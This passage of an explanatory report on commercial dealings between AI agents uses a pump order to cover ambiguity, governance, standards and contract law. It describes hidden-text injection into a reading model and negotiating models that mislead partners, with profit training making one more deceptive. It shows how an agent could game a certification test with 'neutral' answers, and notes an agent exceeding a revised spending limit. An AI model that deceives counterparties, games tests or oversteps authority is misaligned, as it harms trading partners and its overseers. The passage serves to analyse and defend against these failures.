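The separation is incomplete, though. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) notes that models may fail to distinguish instructions from data. The reading model has the same weakness, so hidden text could cause it to enter a wrong price, which the code would process just like a right one. Some information doesn't fit a form, such as the conditions under which a warranty lapses, and each free-text field added for it gives hidden instructions another way to reach the purchasing agent. That agent therefore also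 needs narrow permissions, including a spending limit that no text can change.

### Choosing the reading that pays

The supplier can also exploit the buyer without lying. It needs a term with two defensible readings, a good guess at which one the buyer uses, and a buyer that commits before anyone compares them. The pump order meets all three conditions. The buyer reads the price of 80,000 euros as including 20 per cent tax and 3,000 euros for freight, which would leave the supplier about 63,700 euros for the pumps. The supplier reads it as excluding both, so it keeps the full 80,000 and gains about 16,300 euros from the ambiguity. If the buyer complains, the supplier can show that it has always quoted net prices.

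The purchasing agent can reward this by favouring the first offer it receives. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the models accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third far less often. A supplier that instantly confirms "delivery 5 March" would have an advantage over one that first asks whether the buyer means the arrival date. The buyer can remove this advantage by having its code collect all the offers before the model sees any of them.

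OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers attacks on communication between agents in the seventh entry of its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which drew on more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). Palo Alto Networks, a security company, summarises the entry as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in exchanges between agents. According to Reid and colleagues, OWASP's work on agents identifies semantic divergence as something a hostile agent could exploit.

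The defences attached to the entry mostly check a message's form and origin. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists typed contracts, schema validation, digital signatures and single-use numbers that prevent anyone from resending an old message. The pump order would pass all these checks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts 451 recorded incidents by OWASP's categories, counts an incident under the seventh entry only if somebody injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted or altered a message in transit. This excludes cases where a message arrives intact and the receiver interprets it to its own advantage, so a low count in that category would not be evidence that such exploitation is rare.

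Fixed fields leave fewer ambiguities to exploit. A supplier that has to fill in `arrival_date` can no longer take advantage of the vagueness of "delivery". But a determined supplier can look for another ambiguity, for instance by counting the pumps as arrived when the first of three lorries reaches the gate.

Restating an order's consequences exposes honest errors and also helps protect the buyer from a dishonest supplier. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. If it lists a total price of 80,000 euros and the arrival of all 200 pumps at the site by 5 March, the supplier must either correct it or sign something plainly false. The buyer's agent can ask for this even with no evidence that the supplier is dishonest.

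### False answers in negotiation and testing

As the dialogue about the delivery date showed, an agent can get a wrong correspondence accepted just by misreporting its beliefs. This deception works only if the agent can predict which answer will help it, and if its partner never compares those answers with the agent's later behavior.

Language models mislead each other when they bargain, though at first they profit little from it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ten groceries for up to six rounds. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another model scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant helpfulness against its own interest. The averages for five models lay between 1.01 and 1.26,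 close to the score of 1 for statements that are misleading but technically true. An example would be "We deliver on 5 March" from a supplier that knows the buyer will misunderstand it.

The informed agents still got the worse deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an informed seller against an uninformed buyer, the seller got 29 per cent of the available gain and the buyer got 70 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side making ambitious offers and the informed side giving way.

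Training removed this accidental protection. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. As a seller, it raised the average price by 35 to 47 per cent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer. In an example from a model trained in both roles, the messages stayed as bland as before and only the offers became more aggressive. A filter for deceptive language would miss this, but a price limit in ordinary code would stop it.

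A less obvious way to cheat on a certification test is to answer "neutral" wherever the companies' meanings differ. Suppose the companies use "authorised" differently in 10 per cent of orders and the agents judge 70 orders. The supplier's agent can recognise the seven or so orders where the meanings differ and answer "neutral" to each. That leaves about 63 comparisons without a contradiction, more than the 59 needed for the 5 per cent threshold, and the agent has still given a definite answer in 90 per cent of cases. The companies can forbid neutral answers on orders that commit money. They can also have each agent submit a hash of its answers before it sees the other's, which prevents copying, but an agent that guesses the expected answers will still pass.

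What remains is to make false answers costly later. The buyer can keep the supplier's test answers and compare them with what it does on real orders. A marketplace can publish the results, so that a supplier that cheats one buyer loses others. Let G be the gain from cheating, d the chance that the buyer detects and reports it, and V the future profit that a bad reputation would destroy. Cheating doesn't pay if

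dV > G

Suppose d is one half and the gain is the 16,300 euros from the ambiguous price. A supplier with 100,000 euros of future profit at stake would expect to lose 50,000 by cheating, so it has good reason to be honest. But if it can register under a new name for 500 euros and receive orders at once, it risks only those 500 euros, and its expected loss is 250. Reid and colleagues note that reputation depends on persistent identity.

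A marketplace could demand a deposit instead. In this example the deposit would have to exceed 32,600 euros, which would also keep out small honest suppliers. Tying identities to registered companies is cheaper, but it only makes a new name more expensive. Even an agent that keeps its name can exploit its reputation by behaving well on small orders and cheating on the largest. A buyer can limit the damage by increasing order sizes slowly, or by paying for the pumps only after they arrive.

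### One vocabulary as protection and as target

A common vocabulary makes strategic ambiguity riskier because an agent can no longer pass it off as an honest difference in meaning. If both companies have adopted a published definition under which prices include freight and tax, the supplier can't add those charges to its invoice and call it a difference of custom. Shared terms also make claims easier to check. Tang and colleagues could grade their tools with fixed rules, without a language model, because a product's price or rating means the same thing for every tool.

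This protection is limited, because agreeing on what a claim means does not make it true. In the same experiment, the sellers exaggerated about exactly these well-understood fields.

However, a shared vocabulary may also give attackers a single target. A supplier that finds a gap in the definition of arrival could exploit it against every buyer that uses that definition, and anyone who gained control of the central file could change the meaning of thousands of orders at once. Faghih and colleagues' results offer an indirect parallel, since the same kind of sentence swayed most of the models they tested. But that weakness was in the models, so private vocabularies would not have removed it.

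None of these experiments compared markets with and without a common vocabulary, so the evidence for either view is indirect. For dates, prices and authority, the case for common definitions is stronger than the case for private vocabularies. Private vocabularies still leave gaps, which differ between each pair of companies, and a small buyer has to find them alone. A gap in a public definition hurts more people, but more people are looking for it, and one correction helps everyone who uses the definition.

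A hostile change is easier to contain. The buyer and supplier can name a fixed version of the definitions in each order and include its hash, so that a later edit to the central file does not affect order 4471. However, any mistake in that version would also remain until both agree to replace it.

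## Dividing rules and responsibility between organisations

The buyer and the supplier can correct a shared definition only if both agree, because neither can give the other orders. Inside one company, a manager could simply change it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents by how much common governance binds any two agents that interact.

### Three settings for the same order

They distinguish three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. In open environments there is no central authority, and agents share only the standards that their owners choose to adopt. The pump order could take place in any of them:

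| | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump order | A factory orders from a warehouse of the same company | The companies have a standing contract or trade on one marketplace | The buyer finds the supplier in a public directory |
| Who can fix the vocabulary | A manager | Both companies, or the marketplace's operator | Each side for its own messages |
| Who can inspect the logs | The company | Each company its own, and the other's if the rules allow it | Each company its own, unless a court orders disclosure |
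| Who can stop an agent | The company | Its owner; the operator can also suspend it from the marketplace | Its owner; the other side can only stop dealing with it |
| Who compensates a loss | One department's budget pays another's | The party named by the contract or the marketplace's rules | Whoever the general law holds liable, if the other side can find them |

Even within one company, someone has to notice that two departments use a term differently before a manager can fix it, and a large company may have no single authority in practice. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it governs its own agents. A company may also expect its sales agent to deal only with human customers, but if a customer sends an agent instead, the company no longer governs the whole system.

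Federated rules can come from a marketplace operator or from a contract between two companies. The operator can define "delivery date" once for all its members, though it may choose a definition that suits itself. Two companies with a standing contract have to negotiate each definition but can fit it to their business. In the closest working example that Reid and colleagues describe, as of mid-2026, software agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' side.

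The original pump order belongs in the open setting, since the two companies had never dealt with each other. Contract law still applies, and the buyer can sue if it can identify the supplier, which can be difficult. On Moltbook, the social platform for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues such identities.

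### Who controls the standards

The main bodies working on standards for agents deal mostly with format, identity and security. They leave the meaning of business terms to others.

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation formed in December 2025. It had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to AAIF (2026), but they do not have equal influence. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Governing Board that sets strategy and a Technical Committee that reviews new projects. Each of the eight top-tier members has one seat on the committee. AAIF lists them as Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *project proposals*, an unofficial copy of the foundation's application page, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members, so at least five, before it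 goes to the board. Anyone can attend the committee's meetings or watch the recordings.

AAIF (2026) defines A2A's scope as how agents discover one another, communicate, delegate tasks and exchange results. This covers the form of an order but not what its delivery date means. None of the foundation's seven original working groups is named for vocabulary, although the one on agentic commerce could take it up.

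W3C does more to support shared meaning, mainly by providing languages, such as OWL and JSON-LD, in which others can write definitions. Working groups of member organisations and invited experts write its formal standards, which go through public review and a vote of the members. Anyone can join a community group, but these groups' reports are not W3C standards. One of these groups, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group, works on how agents find, identify and communicate with each other. Schema.org defines terms, and W3C hosts its discussions but does not control it.

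At Ecma International, technical committees draft standards and the ordinary members vote on them in the General Assembly. Ecma's agent protocol, NLIP, leaves the interpretation of messages to the receiving model.

The US standards agency, NIST, started a programme on agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes NIST's plans to help industry develop standards, support open-source protocols, and research the security and identity of agents. In October, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* set out principles for agent identity. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should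 not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not meet every principle.

These principles would help the supplier establish who launched the buyer's agent, but not whether "authorised" means a reserved budget or a manager's signature.

The International Chamber of Commerce has already defined delivery in Incoterms, a set of standard trade terms it has published since 1936. Under the term CPT, a seller delivers by handing the goods to the carrier, while under DAP it delivers when the goods reach the named place, ready for unloading. The seller pays for transport under both terms, so either would also have settled the dispute about freight, though not the one about tax. But Incoterms apply only if the parties include them in their contract, and neither A2A nor MCP requires an order to name one.

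### Who is responsible when both agents followed their own definitions

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe anyone money. Any claim over the pump order is between the two companies, and neither can avoid the contract merely because no employee read the messages. Under the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in contracts, two automated systems can form a contract without human review. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 has a similar rule for "electronic agents", which were much simpler programs at the time.

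These rules establish that software can make a contract, but not what an ambiguous term in that contract means. Courts rely on much older law to decide that. In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving on the ship Peerless from Bombay. Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one, and the court allowed the buyer to refuse the cotton. Lawyers usually explain that the parties had never agreed, since nothing in the contract favoured either ship.

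More often, a court chooses one of the two meanings. In *Frigaliment v B.N.S. International*, a New York case from 1960, a Swiss company ordered chickens and received older stewing birds. It argued that "chicken" meant a young bird for frying or roasting, while the seller used the word for both kinds. The judge found support for each meaning in the trade and ruled against the buyer because it had not proved the narrower one. A company that orders "pumps" and expects the motors to be fitted could lose for the same reason.

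Under the UN's 1980 convention on international sales, courts give a statement the meaning its maker intended if the other party knew that intention or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, they give it the meaning that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. Negotiations, earlier dealings, trade usage and later conduct count as evidence.

The first test is difficult to apply when only software has read the message. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly profited from a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known, and it upheld the trades. That approach suited programs that followed fixed rules. A language-model agent may interpret "delivery date" in a way that no developer considered, so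 a court could learn little about that interpretation from what the developer knew.

Suppose the buyer's agent mentions in an earlier message that a crew will be waiting on 5 March, but no employee sees the message. Courts have no settled rule on whether to treat the supplier as knowing about the crew. The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting addresses a related question by attributing an automated system's actions to whoever uses it. It includes an optional exception for actions the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party should have realised this. The model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it. The exception would also rarely help with the delivery date, because both agents read the date as their companies would have expected.

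The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applied in stages, does not settle the matter either. It regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI systems, but has no rules for interpreting their contracts. Its strictest duties for AI systems concern high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Ordering pumps is not a high-risk use, although controlling pumps in a public water supply could be. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this rule does not cover agents dealing with each other. The Act also calls for written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers, but not between companies whose agents trade with each other.

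The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury, but doesn't compensate companies for losses such as the cost of an idle crew.

### Deciding who pays for the late pumps

In the pump order, the lorry left on 5 March, the pumps arrived on 9 March, and the idle crew cost the buyer 4,000 euros. If the 1980 convention applies, the likely outcome depends on what else the companies can prove:

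| Evidence | Probable meaning of the date | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The order includes "DAP" and the buyer's address | Arrival | Supplier |
| The order includes "CPT" and the buyer's address | Dispatch | Buyer |
| The supplier's staff knew that a crew would be waiting on 5 March | Arrival | Supplier |
| Earlier orders left on the stated date and the buyer never objected | Dispatch | Buyer |
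| None of these | Uncertain, but dispatch has some support | Probably the buyer |

The last row may surprise a buyer that takes delivery to mean arrival. Under the convention, if a sale involves transport and the seller does not have to deliver at a particular place, the seller delivers by handing the goods to the first carrier. A court could read "delivery date" that way, or decide that a reasonable pump supplier would have understood it as the arrival date, especially if the order mentioned installation.

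Even if the date means arrival, the buyer may not recover the full 4,000 euros. The convention limits damages to losses that the supplier foresaw or ought to have foreseen, and reduces them if the buyer failed to take reasonable steps to limit the loss. If the crew could have done other work on 6 March, the supplier can object to paying for that day. If both companies are in the same country, national law applies instead, and the result may differ.

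If a court treated this like the Peerless case, there would be no contract, so the delivery could not count as late. The buyer would have to return the pumps or pay for them, and would have to cover the cost of the crew. Courts are reluctant to rule this way after the seller has delivered the goods and the buyer has accepted them.

### What the companies should agree beforehand

Litigation over 4,000 euros could easily cost more than the claim, so a short agreement is worthwhile for companies that trade regularly. It could include these clauses, with illustrative figures:

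| Subject | Clause for the pump order |
|---|---|
| Definitions and versions | The delivery date is the day all the goods reach the buyer's site. Each order names the version of the definitions that applies to it. |
| Limits on authority | The buyer's agent can order goods for up to 25,000 euros. A larger order binds the buyer only with the signature of a named manager. |
| Notice of changes | Each company gives 14 days' notice before it changes a model, prompt or manual that affects dates, prices or authority. |
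| Shared records | Each company signs and keeps its messages, its agent's readings and the resulting bookings for three years. |
| Disputes | Staff compare the records within two working days. If they disagree, a named expert decides. |

A limit on an agent's authority protects the buyer only if the supplier knows about it, because otherwise the supplier can reasonably rely on an order that exceeds it. Agents also have to check the current limit when they commit. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects this to 10,000 during the negotiation. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's main recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

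The clause on notice cannot cover unannounced changes by a model's supplier, so the agreement should also require regular tests of the important terms.

As Reid and colleagues explain, a signature shows that a company has committed itself to a record's accuracy, which makes it harder to produce a different version after a dispute begins. The signed record may still be false. Companies also have to save the evidence at the time, because they may be unable to recreate it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop of more than 400 people noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. They also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities. For the pump order, these terms should also cover the company that runs the model, since it may have the only record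 of a change.

Reid and colleagues recommend a cancellation period before a deal becomes final. When the period starts matters more than how long it lasts. A 24-hour period starting with the order on 12 February would have ended on 13 February, two days before the supplier booked the lorry and the buyer booked the crew, so nobody would have had a reason to cancel. If the period had instead ended one day after the supplier reported the expected arrival, the buyer could have compared that date with its crew's booking first.

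Such an agreement makes less sense for a single order worth 400 euros. Strangers can instead use a marketplace's rules or include an Incoterm in the order, written as a three-letter code and an address.

### When agents outnumber the people who oversee them

These clauses help only if somebody notices when an agent breaks them, and companies may soon have far more agents than employees to supervise them. Suppose a company's agents handle 2,000 orders a day, and its rules send 5 per cent of those orders to a person for review. At six minutes each, the 100 reviews take two employees a total of ten hours a day. If the number of orders triples, the reviews take 30 hours, and the same two employees can keep up only by spending less time on each.

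Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the software has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more staff. They also recommend planting known errors among the cases to measure whether reviewers still catch them. A company should know this before a dispute, because a human approval step is weak evidence of care if reviewers approve everything.

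Some failures will still happen too fast for anyone to review. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at the same workshop warned of this and that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. Until such guidance exists, ordinary code has to enforce the most important limits, such as a maximum number of orders per hour.

Agents that trade repeatedly may also develop an efficient shorthand that no employee understands. Reid and colleagues propose that the agents also produce a readable account of each exchange, but warn that this account may not match the agents' real reasons. For a purchase, the companies can avoid part of this problem by agreeing that only the final order is binding and that it must use readable fields with agreed definitions. A court could then find out what the companies agreed without decoding the shorthand,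 but investigators would still need to decode it to find out whether one agent had deceived the other.

The risk is different when many agents share one error. Suppose 500 companies use the same purchasing agent, each places one order a month, and each order has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong delivery date:

```
expected errors in a month          500 × 0.01 = 5
if errors are independent           usually between 1 and 10 wrong orders
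if all agents fail together         99 months in 100: none
                                    1 month in 100:   500 wrong orders
```

The average is the same, but the supplier can handle five rescheduled lorries much more easily than 500. One update to the agent or to a widely used definition could cause the second pattern. A buyer that looks only at its own order would see a single mistake, so somebody has to compare results across companies.

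Using different models reduces this risk less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, though some of that agreement was chance if the questions offered only a few answers. They also describe an experiment called AI Village, in which agents built on models from several companies shared an online workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

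Agents can also cause trouble together even when none of them makes a mistake. If one supplier cuts its price slightly, hundreds of purchasing agents may switch to it at once. That supplier then runs short of pumps and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next one. A marketplace can dampen this cycle by delaying orders before they take effect, or by pausing trade when too many buyers switch together. In an open environment, no operator can pause everyone's agents. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted legitimate business while stopping a failure that was spreading between platforms.

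### Common standards or diversity

Common standards save work. According to AAIF, before A2A engineers had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks. Standards also make it easier to change suppliers, and they help small companies that cannot persuade a large customer to adopt their format. AAIF argues that neutral governance is also necessary, because A2A's supporters include direct competitors that would not depend on a protocol owned by one of them.

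Neutral here means no single company is in control. Large technology and software companies dominate the Technical Committee, and pump makers have no seat on it. This matters little for a message format, which works the same way for pumps and insurance. It would matter much more if the committee began to define "delivery" or "authorised", because a definition can shift costs from one party to the other.

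Competition between standards has some value while nobody knows which design is best. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists at least eight protocols for agents, including a new discovery protocol written by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. She points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. A single standard for discovery could therefore give its owners power over suppliers. David Mooter, an analyst she quotes, calls the proliferation of protocols a "land grab". If companies publish rival standards mainly to gain control, customers pay for the extra work and get little useful experimentation in return. Adopting the same standard may not be enough, since Reid and colleagues warn that vendors can implement it in incompatible ways.

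The strongest argument for diversity in vocabularies is that businesses as different as leasing and manufacturing need different concepts. The risk of a single point of failure is a better reason to vary models and software than to vary definitions. When two companies use different software, sharing a definition of delivery does not spread a fault from one program to the other. Companies that use the same software with different definitions share its weaknesses and also misunderstand each other.

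A standard vocabulary can also include separate terms for different meanings of the same word. The current edition of Incoterms, for example, defines eleven delivery terms, and each pair of companies chooses the one that suits its transport and its bargain. A pump trade association could do the same for authorisation, with one published term for a reserved budget and another for a manager's signature. The supplier could still accept orders on either basis, but its agent would have to specify which.
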